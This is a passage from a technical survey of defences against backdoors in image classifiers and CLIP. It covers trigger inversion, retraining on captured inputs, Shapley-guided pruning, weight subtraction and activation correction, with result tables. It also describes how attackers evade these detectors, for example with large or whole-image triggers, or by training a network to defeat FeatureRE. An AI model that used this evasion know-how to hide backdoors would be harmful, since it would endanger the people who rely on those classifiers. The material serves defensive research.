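over the clean pictures x. The first term is low when the network f gives the label y_t to pictures with the pattern. The second is the total opacity of the mask, so it favours small triggers. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the pictures.

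If an attacker has trained the network to classify any sign that has a small sticker as "speed limit", a small pattern is enough to produce that label. Other labels usually need much larger patterns, so the defender suspects any label whose pattern is unusually small. Specifically, the defender flags a label if its pattern size is below the median by more than twice a robust measure of spread.

This rule identified all six backdoored networks in the main tests, though it also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor in one face recogniser. Searching all 1,283 labels of that network took 5.2 hours, about as long as training a CycleGAN. Dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

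The search often found patterns smaller than the real triggers. The next table gives their sizes as total opacity in pixels, and attack success after retraining on pictures with either the recovered or the real trigger.

| Network | Real trigger | Recovered trigger | Attack success after retraining on recovered trigger | After retraining on real trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 | 0.57% | 0.29% |
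| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 | 6.70% | 0% |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 | 6.09% | 1.41% |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 | 0% | 0% |

These results suggest that repair data don't need an exact copy of the trigger, although the real trigger worked better on three of the face recognisers. The strongest evidence comes from the 65-person network, where the recovered trigger was less than a third of the real one's size. Retraining with it lowered attack success from 97% to 6%, while retraining on clean pictures alone left it at 93%. The last two rows are weaker evidence because clean pictures alone lowered attack success to 11% and 0%.

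The size comparison fails when the trigger is large. On traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, Wang, Yao and colleagues could no longer identify the target label once the trigger, a white square, was larger than 14 × 14 pixels (19% of the picture), because the recovered pattern was then about as large as the patterns for the other labels. The limit was 18% of the picture for digits and 39% for faces. They point out that people notice large triggers more easily, but a photo filter changes the whole picture and may look ordinary.

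Captured inputs make the biggest difference for triggers like these. When Veldanda and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on eight of their networks, it found the right target label for only two. When they gave it the right label, retraining on the triggers it recovered still left 38% attack success for the sunglasses and 99.8% for the two-shape trigger. Their own method left 0% and 2.3%, respectively. Trigger size may not be the only reason Neural Cleanse did worse, since sunglasses probably cover less of a face than the largest square that Wang, Yao and colleagues detected. Sunglasses also have a more complicated shape and colouring than a white square.

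Newer inversion methods have narrowed this gap. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues train a trigger generator using only the suspect network and ten clean pictures per class. Their method, FeatureRE, looks for a transformation that gives a small group of the network's internal activations nearly the same values on every picture, rather than for a fixed pattern of pixels. They observed this regularity in six kinds of backdoor, including warps and input-dependent triggers.

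The search requires that the transformation change the picture only slightly, that the activations in the group vary little between pictures, and that the group be small. FeatureRE distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones with 93% average accuracy. For input-dependent triggers on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 95%, compared with 50% to 58% for four earlier inversion methods.

FeatureRE still depends on assumptions that a generator trained on captured inputs doesn't need. Its limit on how much the picture can change could rule out a large opaque trigger such as sunglasses, which Wang, Mei and colleagues didn't test. An attacker can also train the network to break the regularity that FeatureRE assumes in its activations. This lowered detection accuracy to 65%, although the network's clean accuracy also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%. Such training wouldn't hide the sticker in a quarantined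 photograph, so a defender who managed to flag enough of them could still learn the trigger.

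## Repairing the weights by retraining or pruning

Once a trigger generator works, the defender has what was missing before release: pictures that carry the attacker's trigger and have correct labels. Veldanda and colleagues use them to retrain the deployed networks:

1. Run the generator on the clean validation pictures and keep their labels.
2. Fine-tune the patched network on the generated and clean pictures together.
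3. Fine-tune the original network on the same pictures.
4. Redeploy the two networks as a pair, with the same disagreement rule.

The clean pictures keep the networks accurate on ordinary inputs.

Retraining both networks in step 3 keeps the quarantine free for new triggers. The system never returns the original network's label when the two disagree, even without this step. But if the original kept responding to the sticker, every later input with the sticker would cause another disagreement, and the quarantine would fill with examples of a trigger the defender had already dealt with.

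### Results when a fifth of the inputs carry a trigger

In the main experiments, 20% of incoming inputs carried a trigger. The table gives the percentages for the original network, the patched copy and the network after online repair. For networks with three triggers, it lists the attack success rates for lipstick, eyebrow highlighter and sunglasses, in that order.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
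| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, all-to-all | 97.76 → 95.30 → 96.21 | 95.91 → 0 → 0 |
| Two shapes together | 87.71 → 83.60 → 84.14 | 99.90 → 4.36 → 2.31 |
| Sticky note | 95.46 → 92.90 → 93.01 | 99.82 → 13.37 → 0 |
| Photo filter | 95.08 → 93.26 → 92.30 | 90.06 → 3.28 → 3.24 |
| Sunglasses | 97.89 → 94.18 → 92.03 | 99.98 → 35.22 → 0 |
| Lipstick | 97.19 → 93.99 → 93.15 | 91.51 → 32.34 → 0 |
| Three triggers, one target | 95.84 → 92.81 → 92.37 | 92.2, 92.2, 100 → 36.5, 3.1, 0 → 1.86, 0, 0 |
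| Three triggers, three targets | 95.93 → 92.20 → 91.48 | 91.5, 91.4, 100 → 30, 7.1, 13.6 → 0, 0, 1.2 |

The attack success rate ended below 4% in every case. Clean accuracy ended an average of 3.5 points below the original. Making the patched copy caused most of that loss, and the online repair caused only about 0.4 points. On three of the networks, the online repair recovered some accuracy. The sunglasses network lost the most, 5.86 points in all, including 2.15 during the online repair.

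The evidence for learning from captured inputs comes mainly from the faces and the sticky note, where the patched copy still gave the attacker's label to 13–37% of pictures with at least one trigger.

Retraining also removed the red-square backdoor from the larger ImageNet network. Attack success fell from 43.45% in the patched copy to 0%, and clean accuracy ended at 68.27%, compared with 71.88% for the original network.

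Veldanda and colleagues also tested the whole defence against attackers who add noise to the training pictures to resist the first stage. After online repair, attack success was at most 3.48% for every trigger with a reported result. Clean accuracy again fell by about 3.5 points on average, although some of these networks started out less accurate. For a clean-label attack, in which the attacker puts the trigger only on training pictures that truly belong to the target class, attack success fell from 100% to 2.67% and then to 0%.

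The distillation method NAD, run on two of the networks for comparison, left an attack success rate of 75.66% for the lipstick trigger in the network with three targets and 99% for the two-shape trigger.

They argue that the defence gives the attacker two bad options. If the attacker seldom uses the trigger, it produces few wrong labels, and if the attacker uses it often, the quarantine fills and leads to a repair. For example, when 4% of inputs carry the sunglasses trigger, the patched copy gives the attacker's label to about 1.4% of all inputs until the repair is ready. This is a good argument about an attacker who wants to cause many errors, but it applies less to one who only needs to get through a locked door once.

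### Repair with fewer clean pictures

In this method, the defender uses the clean validation pictures to make the patched copy, train the generator and retrain the networks, so a small validation set could weaken every stage. Veldanda and colleagues repeated four of the experiments with only part of the set. Each table cell gives attack success after online repair, with clean accuracy in brackets.

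| Attack | A quarter of the set | Half | Three quarters | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunglasses | 33.71% (85.58%) | 11.12% (87.60%) | 2.31% (90.05%) | 0% (92.03%) |
| Lipstick | 3.84% (88.41%) | 2.50% (89.30%) | 0% (92.45%) | 0% (93.15%) |
| Sticky note | 5.19% (91.09%) | 0% (93.32%) | 0% (91.27%) | 0% (93.01%) |
| ImageNet, red square | 0% (66.47%) | 0% (67.00%) | 0% (67.84%) | 0% (68.27%) |

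When the defender had only a quarter of the face set, about two pictures per person, the patched copy still gave the attacker's label to 87.37% of faces with sunglasses, so the two networks disagreed on few triggered inputs. By the purity formula, 31–54% of the quarantined inputs would then have carried the trigger, compared with 67–81% with the full set.

Low purity is probably only part of the explanation. With the full set, the repair also worked at triggered shares just above 4%, where the quarantine was no purer than it was here. Retraining on two pictures per person is a likely second cause. Clean accuracy fell by almost 10 points during the online repair alone, which suggests that the network was overfitting to the particular pictures instead of learning to recognize the people in them.

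The lipstick attack used equally few faces and ended with a 3.84% success rate, but clean accuracy also fell by more than 5 points during online repair. A defender with very little clean data could therefore stop the attack but leave the classifier too inaccurate to use.

### Several triggers, one after another

When Veldanda and colleagues held the sunglasses trigger back until after the first repair, they used the face recogniser with three triggers and three targets. The full results were:

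| Stage | Clean accuracy | Lipstick | Eyebrow highlighter | Sunglasses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patched copy | 92.13% | 30% | 7.12% | 13.77% |
| After the lipstick and highlighter attacks | 91.51% | 0% | 0% | 6.67% |
| After the sunglasses attack | 91.31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first repair halved the success of the sunglasses trigger, which the defender hadn't yet seen. This may be because eyebrow highlighter and sunglasses change neighbouring parts of the face, or because further fine-tuning weakened the backdoor. The second repair didn't bring the earlier triggers back. Together, the two repairs reduced clean accuracy by 0.82 points, much less than the 3.8 points the defender had already lost by making the patched copy.

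Few attacks need to succeed before the second repair if the retrained original network still responds to the sunglasses. If it gave the attacker's label to every picture with sunglasses, about 14 of these pictures would get through while the defender captured 200. The two networks still differed enough after one repair, but the experiment does not show how many rounds that difference would last.

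### Pruning with a single batch of inputs

Guan and colleagues' method, TTBD (Test-Time Backdoor Defense), repairs the network using one batch of 100 unlabelled inputs, about 10 of which carry a trigger. It identifies some of the triggered pictures, finds the neurons the attack depends on, and removes those neurons. It doesn't need a generator, a patched copy or any clean labelled data.

To find the triggered pictures, TTBD prunes the network separately for each picture in the batch:

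1. Find neurons that are highly active on this picture but contribute little to the network's predictions on the batch as a whole.
2. Remove them, stopping if accuracy falls below a set level.
3. Run the entire batch through the pruned network and count the predictions that have changed.

If the picture is a stop sign with a sticker, its most active neurons probably include the ones that respond to the sticker. Removing them changes the predictions for the other signs with stickers as well as for some ordinary signs. If the picture is clean, mainly the ordinary predictions change. With the original network's label for picture j written as cⱼ and the pruned network's as c′ⱼ, the score is

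PCS = (number of pictures j for which c′ⱼ ≠ cⱼ) / n,

where n is the size of the batch. A high score is suspicious.

As an invented example, suppose 10 of 100 pictures carry the trigger. Pruning guided by a clean picture changes the labels of 12 clean pictures and no triggered ones, so the score is 0.12. Pruning guided by a triggered picture also changes the labels of 12 clean pictures, but it changes 9 triggered ones too, so the score is 0.21. The difference comes only from the triggered pictures, so it can't be much larger than their share of the set. If only one picture in 100 carried the trigger, the two scores would differ by about 0.01, which ordinary variation between pictures could easily hide.

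### Shapley values

TTBD treats the six highest-scoring pictures as triggered, then selects which neurons to remove. Activation is a poor basis for this selection because a neuron can be active on a triggered picture without affecting the label.

Removing neurons one at a time and measuring the effect isn't a reliable way to find those responsible for a backdoor. If two neurons can each carry the whole attack, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still carries it. The Shapley value avoids this problem by measuring a neuron's effect with many combinations of the other neurons removed. It comes from game theory, where it is used to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players.

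Let V(S) be the attack success rate, or the accuracy, of the network when only the neurons in the set S remain. The defender removes all the neurons in a random order π and records how much V falls when each one goes. The Shapley value of neuron i is its average fall over all possible orders:

φᵢ = E_π[V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where S is the set of neurons that remain after neuron i has gone.

In a toy network with three neurons, the trigger works on 90% of pictures when all three are present. The attack depends on neuron A, but without neuron B it works on only 30% of pictures. Neuron C plays no part in the attack. The table shows how many percentage points the attack's success rate falls as each neuron is removed.

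| Order of removal | Fall when A goes | Fall when B goes | Fall when C goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The three averages add up to 90, so the method shares out the whole attack success rate without counting any of it twice.

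The defender does the same calculation for accuracy. Suppose the toy network classifies 92% of clean pictures correctly and would get 10% right by guessing. If A adds 2 points, B adds 40 and C adds 40, regardless of the order in which they are added, those are their Shapley values for accuracy. Removing A would end the attack and leave 90% accuracy, while removing B would leave 30% attack success and 52% accuracy.

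TTBD therefore removes the neurons whose Shapley values are among the highest for attack success and among the lowest for accuracy. Using attack success alone would often remove neurons like B. It would also be sensitive to detection mistakes, since any clean picture among the six makes the neurons that classify it seem to be part of the attack.

The accuracy list uses the average size of each change, ignoring its sign. A neuron that raises accuracy by 5 points in half the orders and lowers it by 5 in the other half has an ordinary Shapley value of zero, but removing it could still reduce accuracy.

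Real networks have thousands of neurons, so there are far too many orders in which to remove them to try every one. Guan and colleagues average over about 40 random orders, and stop each one once attack success or accuracy is close to zero, because removing the remaining neurons can hardly lower it further.

The batch has no labels, so the defender uses the original network's predictions instead. For a triggered picture, the prediction is the attacker's label, which the defender needs to measure attack success. The predictions are less suitable for measuring accuracy, because if 10% of the batch carries a trigger, up to 10 points of the measured accuracy comes from the attack succeeding. If most of the batch were triggered, the backdoor neurons would look essential and the rule might keep them. The largest triggered share tested was 20%, which caused no visible harm.

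### How well TTBD works

Guan and colleagues compared their own detector with TeCo, the test that applies many kinds of damage to each picture, followed by the same pruning. The supplement to *Backdoor Defense via Test Time Detecting and Repairing*, the later version of their work, adds the DenseNet161 and CIFAR-100 results. These are averages over five to seven attacks, in percent:

| Dataset and network | Attack success before | After, own detector | After, TeCo | Clean accuracy before | After, own detector |
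| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.18 | 2.32 | 1.55 | 92.31 | 89.67 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 85.40 | 2.64 | 65.59 | 89.88 | 87.57 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet161 | 88.28 | 3.53 | 30.98 | 83.65 | 80.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 91.51 | 1.88 | 13.86 | 67.83 | 65.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.01 | 2.11 | 2.12 | 54.31 | 50.12 |

The VGG19 results show that the pruning depends heavily on detection. TeCo's AUROC on that architecture was about 50%, no better than guessing, and five of the seven attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time after the repair. With the pruning-based detector, none of the seven succeeded more than 5% of the time.

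An ablation on ResNet-18 tested the two parts of the method separately. With randomly chosen pictures instead of detected ones, attack success after pruning averaged 65.23% and clean accuracy 83.73%. When Guan and colleagues used the pictures their own detector selected but replaced Shapley values with activation, attack success averaged 16.37%, mostly because of the fixed-patch trigger (51.53%) and a low-frequency trigger (35.74%). They attribute the remaining attack success partly to the small number of selected pictures and to the clean ones among them.

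The result with random pictures also suggests what happens when there is no attack. TTBD always treats the six highest-scoring pictures as triggered, even if none of them is. The defender would then remove neurons based on clean pictures, and the loss might be similar to the 8.6 points in the ablation. A defender would be wise to look for evidence of an attack before running the method, such as a rise in disagreements between two networks.

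Accuracy also fell more than average for some attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, removing an input-dependent trigger lowered clean accuracy from 57.75% to 47.63%. Guan and colleagues attribute the larger losses on this dataset to a lack of spare neurons in networks trained on it, and say that fine-tuning on clean pictures could recover some accuracy.

The unflagged inputs in the batch are a bad source of clean images for fine-tuning, because the detector misses some triggered inputs. Those would enter the fine-tuning set with the attacker's label and could preserve the backdoor.

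TTBD needs very few triggered pictures. On VGG19, the attack success rate was 2.62% with five triggered pictures in a batch of 50, and 2.79% with five in a batch of 100. At least one of the six selected pictures must have been clean in each case, since only five were triggered.

Repair is harder when few inputs contain the trigger. At a 1% share, many batches of 100 contain no triggered inputs, so the defender has to pool inputs. Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and used TeCo together with their own detector. On ResNet-18, this lowered average attack success to 5.70%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.31% to 84.50%. The fixed patch and the blend remained the most successful attacks, at 9.67% and 8.98%. They didn't report this test for VGG19, where TeCo would probably have added little.

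### Captured pictures against reconstructed triggers

Shapley pruning is older than TTBD. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) applied it to models before release, using triggers that the defender reconstructs by trigger inversion. The supplement to *Backdoor Defense via Test Time Detecting and Repairing* compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, which gives a fairly direct measure of how much captured inputs help.

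The older method worked when inversion succeeded. It reduced attack success to 2.44% for a fixed patch and 1.70% for a warp, but left it between 89% and 97% for the blended, low-frequency and sinusoidal triggers. Its average attack success over the five attacks was 57.14%, compared with 2.20% for TTBD. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the older method, at 90.40% compared with 89.63% for TTBD.

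### Retraining and pruning compared

| | *NNoculation* | TTBD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean labelled pictures | From 9 per class (faces) to 500 per class (CIFAR-10) | None |
| Captured inputs | 200 flagged inputs | 100 unflagged inputs with about 10 triggered, or 2,000 at a 1% share |
| Main computation | Tens of minutes for the patched copy, then about five hours for the generator | At least 10,000 predictions to check one batch, then about 40 removal orders for the Shapley values |
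| Networks running after repair | Two | One |
| Average loss of clean accuracy | 3.5 points | 2.3 to 4.2 points, or 7.8 at a 1% share |

The accuracy losses come from different networks and attacks, so they don't show which method reduces accuracy less. Guan and colleagues compared their method with fine-pruning, ANP and a defence that controls the training, but not with *NNoculation*.

Xu and colleagues found that pruning without further training lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 networks that had never had an effective backdoor. Fine-tuning changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points on networks that started at about 91.5%, and raised it by 6 to 7 points on those that started at about 83%. TTBD's typical loss is therefore about what pruning causes even when there is no effective backdoor to remove. *NNoculation* loses more accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, mostly because its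 first stage deliberately uses the harshest settings that its accuracy limit allows.

A defender with enough clean pictures has good reason to prefer retraining, because it trains the network on the correct label for each triggered picture. Pruning removes the neurons behind the wrong answer and relies on the remaining neurons to produce the right one. Retraining should therefore be more accurate on triggered pictures, but neither set of experiments measured this. Pruning is the realistic choice when the defender has no labelled pictures or can't wait five hours for retraining.

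The two methods could also work together, though nobody appears to have tried this. When 1% of inputs carry the sunglasses trigger, the two-network rule produces a quarantine in which 8–15% of inputs carry it, close to the 10% share in TTBD's main tests. The defender could run TTBD's detector on the quarantine instead of pooling 20 batches. The accuracy calculation should still use a sample of all inputs, because at least one of the networks is wrong on most of the clean pictures in the quarantine.

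### Newer repairs that use triggered examples

*NNoculation* (2021) and TTBD (2023) have results only for image classifiers that are small by present standards. In 2025, Abbasi and colleagues still cited TTBD as their example of test-time repair. More recent work has improved the repair itself, but usually starts with a given set of triggered examples instead of collecting them from a stream of inputs.

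Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, repair CLIP, a large network that learns from pictures and their captions. Their method, TBAR, first makes the backdoor stronger. The defender fine-tunes the original network on triggered pictures with the attacker's label, which moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₁. The difference τ = θ₁ − θ₀ should point in the direction of the backdoor, so the defender moves the weights the opposite way:

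θ_new = θ₀ − ατ.

The defender chooses α, which sets the distance, by trying several values on a validation set. The method assumes that the backdoor and the normal task occupy separate directions in the space of weights, so that subtracting the backdoor leaves the normal task nearly intact. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this by adding the two directions in different amounts. They found a wide range over which the backdoor direction affected only pictures containing the trigger and the normal-task direction affected only clean pictures.

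With 2,000 triggered images, TBAR lowered attack success below 2% for patch, blend and warp triggers on three datasets, including ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. Further experiments used complete CLIP models with backdoors. The next table gives clean accuracy and attack success on ImageNet for the larger of two models. BadCLIP is a patch that the attacker optimised against CLIP.

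| Repair | Patch | Blend | BadCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.89%, 99.93% | 74.76%, 99.94% | 74.83%, 99.97% |
| CleanCLIP, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pictures | 68.99%, 1.38% | 69.29%, 0.27% | 70.56%, 73.63% |
| TBAR, 1,500 pictures with the real trigger | 74.16%, 0.14% | 74.25%, 0.19% | 72.67%, 0.14% |
| TBAR, pictures with an inverted trigger | 74.26%, 15.28% | 73.68%, 1.20% | Inversion fails |

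The last two rows again show an advantage for real triggers. A defender who had captured triggered inputs could remove BadCLIP, but one relying on trigger inversion couldn't start the repair, because the inversion method doesn't detect that backdoor.

A simpler method, gradient ascent, also uses triggered pictures with the attacker's label, but trains the network not to predict that label. It did about as well as TBAR after one or two passes through the data. Further passes often made clean accuracy collapse, so the defender has to stop training before that happens.

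TBAR would partly suit a quarantine because it needs the attacker's label rather than the true one, and the original network has already supplied that label for every triggered input it got wrong. The defender wouldn't need to train a generator. But Abdelraheem and colleagues used sets in which every picture was triggered, while a real quarantine would also hold clean pictures flagged by mistake. The original network labels most of those correctly, so subtracting what it learns from them could remove some of its normal ability. Having few pictures may be less of a problem, since larger sets brought no clear improvement.

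The repair can also transfer to other networks. Subtracting a τ computed on a backdoored ImageNet model from a CIFAR-100 model with the same patch and target reduced attack success from 99.93% to 0.02%. On a third model with the same patch but a different target, attack success fell from 91.20% to 0.99%. Transfer was worse for a blended trigger with a different target, where clean accuracy fell by 12 points. All of these models started from the same pre-trained CLIP network, so a defender shouldn't expect an unrelated network's weights to correspond closely enough for the repair to transfer.

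Other recent methods are closer to retraining on correct labels. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) stamps a recovered trigger on clean pictures, keeps their true labels and trains only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the network. If the recovered trigger is spread over the whole picture, the method uses ordinary clean fine-tuning instead, because its stamp can't represent distortions such as warping. A generator trained on captured inputs might supply examples of these triggers.

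*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) trains the network on pairs made up of a clean input and the same input with a trigger. The loss penalises differences between the network's predictions for the two inputs and between its internal representations of them. It also includes the usual loss on clean data and a penalty for moving far from the original weights. The method needs triggers as well as clean data, and *NNoculation*'s generator produces such pairs. The contrastive method's loss would compare the two pictures in each pair, while *NNoculation* treats them as separate training examples.

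SHARPEN, the method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adjusts suspicious neurons instead of deleting them. It estimates each neuron's contribution, or Shapley value, on triggered images in both the backdoored network and a clean version from before the attack, and selects the neurons whose contributions differ most. It then searches for small changes to their weights by trying random adjustments and concentrating on the ones that work best.

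In one test, adjusting the selected neurons lowered attack success by 99%, while adjusting the same number of randomly chosen ones lowered it by 0.5%. A complete repair took 80 seconds on average. Clean accuracy fell by about 1% on CIFAR-10, but by 11% for a patch trigger on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

On traffic signs, the repair raised accuracy by 4.7% on average. The backdoored networks had started at 86–88%, while the same architecture without a backdoor scored 98.98%, so the repair recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the attack.

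A defender who received a backdoored network from someone else has no clean version of it. The patched copy might work instead, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this, and a copy that still contained a third of the backdoor could cause the method to miss some of the neurons it is meant to find.

All of these repairs change the weights. *InstantForget* (2026) points out that after deployment a defender may not have permission to do this, or may lack the data for retraining. Its method, like that of Ahlers and colleagues, leaves the weights unchanged and edits the network's internal activations as each input passes through.

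## Correcting predictions without changing the weights

Some defenders can't change the network's weights, for example because it runs on another company's server. Others can retrain the network but need it to label every input correctly until the repair is ready. Both can correct each prediction as the network makes it, either by editing the internal activations or by cleaning the image beforehand.

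### FIRE: subtracting the trigger inside the network

The activations at one layer of a network are a list of numbers, which defines a point in a high-dimensional space. Ahlers and colleagues assume that at some layer the trigger moves this point by roughly the same distance in the same direction, whatever the picture shows. Their method, FIRE, estimates that movement and subtracts it.

They tested the assumption on 21 backdoored networks, one for each of seven backdoors in each of three combinations of dataset and architecture. They ran 100 pictures through each network with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in activations. They then subtracted this average from the activations of triggered pictures and let the remaining layers finish the classification. At the best of five layers, accuracy on triggered inputs came within 1 point of clean accuracy for 10 of the 21 networks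 (they report "over half") and within 5.3 points for all but two.

The best layer for subtracting the trigger depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, subtracting a blended trigger after the first layer gave 93.0% accuracy on triggered inputs, compared with 50.6% after the last block of layers. For an input-dependent trigger, accuracy was 2.7% after the first layer and 88.1% after the last block.

### Estimating the direction from flagged inputs

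After release, the defender doesn't have the same picture with and without the trigger. FIRE instead uses three averages at each layer:

- μ_clean, the average activations for a small set of clean pictures;
- μ_flag, the average for the flagged inputs so far;
- μ_aug, the average for blurred and recoloured copies of those flagged inputs.

The difference between μ_flag and μ_clean should be mostly the trigger, because the contents of the pictures average out. The difference between μ_flag and μ_aug should also be mostly the trigger, if blurring and recolouring damage it more than they damage the rest of the picture. FIRE combines the two:

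b = λ(μ_flag − μ_clean) + (1 − λ)(μ_flag − μ_aug), with λ = 0.5.

If h(x) is the list of activations for input x, the corrected list is

h′ = h(x) − αb, with α = 1.

For each flagged input, the system does the following:

1. Record the network's ordinary label.
2. At the earliest layer under consideration, add the input and its altered copy to the running averages and recalculate b.
3. Subtract b and run the rest of the network.
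4. If the label has changed, return the new label and stop. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 and 3 at the next layer.
5. If no layer changes the label, return the ordinary one.

In an invented example with two activations, the network outputs "speed limit" if the first number is above 4. Otherwise it outputs "stop" if the second number is above 4.5, and "yield" if it isn't. The clean average is (2, 2), and the sticker adds (6, 2). The sticker therefore moves a stop sign from (1, 5) to (7, 7) and changes the output from "stop" to "speed limit".

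Suppose this sign is the third flagged input, after two others at (9, 3) and (8, 2). The flagged average is (8, 4), which differs from the clean average by (6, 2). If blurring removes half of the sticker's effect, the average of the altered copies is (5, 3), which differs from the clean average by (3, 1). The estimate b is halfway between these differences, at (4.5, 1.5). Subtracting b from this sign's (7, 7) gives (2.5, 5.5), and the prediction becomes "stop".

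If the same sign had arrived first, the flagged average would have been the sign itself, at (7, 7), with its blurred copy at (4, 6). The estimate would then be (4, 3) and the corrected point (3, 4), which the network labels "yield". In general, with α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the first corrected point is always halfway between the clean average and the altered copy:

h′ = ½μ_clean + ½h(altered copy).

Half of the first answer therefore comes from an average of unrelated pictures, which helps explain why FIRE often starts badly.

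### Results over the first ten inputs

With FIRE, a ResNet-18 network's accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 inputs averaged 21.83% at the first flagged input and 72.78% at the tenth. Accuracy on clean inputs averaged about 90%, so FIRE was still about 17 percentage points short of full recovery.

Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE with two methods that clean the picture. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture slightly and pads it back to its original size. ZIP, from *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023), blurs the picture and restores it with an image generator. The table gives percentage accuracy on triggered inputs for two of the three combinations. FIRE's figures are for the first and tenth flagged inputs.

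| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: FIRE | ShrinkPad | ZIP | Traffic signs: FIRE | ShrinkPad | ZIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed patch | 22.6 → 86.2 | 67.4 | 27.2 | 76.5 → 87.0 | 27.1 | 6.3 |
| Blend | 25.4 → 64.0 | 33.8 | 45.0 | 34.6 → 61.9 | 4.1 | 31.3 |
| Blind (altered training code) | 3.8 → 69.8 | 26.9 | 0.6 | 21.9 → 49.0 | 33.7 | 27.7 |
| BPP (fewer colour levels) | 29.4 → 78.2 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 85.3 → 82.7 | 28.2 | 69.9 |
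| FTrojan (frequency pattern) | 29.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 | 61.0 | 79.2 → 76.4 | 91.7 | 67.6 |
| Input-dependent | 24.6 → 72.1 | 62.4 | 40.2 | 71.2 → 61.9 | 58.5 | 50.4 |
| Warp | 17.6 → 71.4 | 65.6 | 33.6 | 20.3 → 42.3 | 41.7 | 31.3 |

FIRE beat ZIP on 9 of the 21 networks at the first input and on all 21 by the tenth. It was also about a hundred times faster, taking 11 to 27 milliseconds per input on an A100 graphics card, while ZIP took 1.4 to 1.6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres in 1.5 seconds and less than 40 centimetres in 27 milliseconds.

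ShrinkPad takes only 3 to 5 milliseconds. It beat FIRE on 17 of the 21 networks at the first input, but on only two by the tenth. An attacker who needs to fool a door lock only once would therefore usually have a better chance against FIRE than ShrinkPad.

FIRE and ShrinkPad work well together. Ahlers and colleagues tried a version of FIRE that uses only altered copies made with ShrinkPad, without the clean average. The first answer was then the same as ShrinkPad's, and accuracy improved with further inputs for six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10. This combination looks like a better starting point than the default settings, at least for that dataset.

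Accuracy doesn't always improve with more inputs. On traffic signs, it fell between the first and tenth inputs for three backdoors, and by more than 9 points for the input-dependent one. One possible reason is that the first correction uses a blurred copy of the same picture, which may destroy a delicate trigger. Later corrections rely more on an average over other pictures, whose triggers may differ.

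The most worrying result for a car is the one for warped traffic signs. At the tenth input, the network still misread 58% of them, although subtraction with paired pictures at the best layer had given 96.1% accuracy. The trigger had a consistent direction in this network, so the problem was either estimating that direction from a few inputs or choosing the layer. FIRE accepts the first change of label, and an early layer can change one wrong label to another.

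### When some of the flagged inputs are clean

FIRE assumes that another detector has already flagged the triggered inputs. Ahlers and colleagues suggest SCALE-UP for this, but Guo and colleagues found that it may fail on traffic signs.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 simulated imperfect detection by mixing clean pictures into the flagged inputs. At the tenth input, average accuracy fell by 1.22 points when 10% were clean and by 4.25 points when 20% were. Accuracy fell most for the warp backdoor, by 12.44 points at 20%, but rose by 5.67 points for the blended trigger.

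The results for the first input suggest another problem. Average accuracy fell from 21.83% to 19.70% with 10% clean pictures and to 17.97% with 20%, even though no earlier false alarm can have spoiled the estimate at that point. These falls are almost proportional to the share of clean pictures, probably because the averages include those pictures and FIRE initially got nearly all of them wrong. The stopping rule would cause this, because if the network has labelled a clean stop sign correctly, changing the label is a mistake.

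A real quarantine could also be much less pure, as in the sunglasses case. The clean inputs in it would dilute μ_flag − μ_clean, just as they dilute the difference between average pictures, and FIRE would subtract too little. A defender who could estimate the purity might increase α to compensate, but this would do more damage to the clean inputs flagged by mistake.

Several triggers would cause a similar difficulty, since their average might not match any of them. Ahlers and colleagues leave to future work backdoors that need more than one direction.

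### ZIP: blurring the picture and restoring it

FIRE needs access to the network's activations, which a customer renting a classifier over the internet doesn't have. That customer can still clean the picture, since this doesn't require the activations.

Blurring can destroy a trigger, but it also removes details that the classifier needs. ZIP restores the details with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Left to itself, the generator would produce an unrelated picture, so Shi and colleagues make it follow the blurred one. Let A be the blurring operation, which replaces each block of pixels with its average, and let A† enlarge the result to the original size. Any picture x is then the sum of a coarse part and a detailed part:

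x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x,

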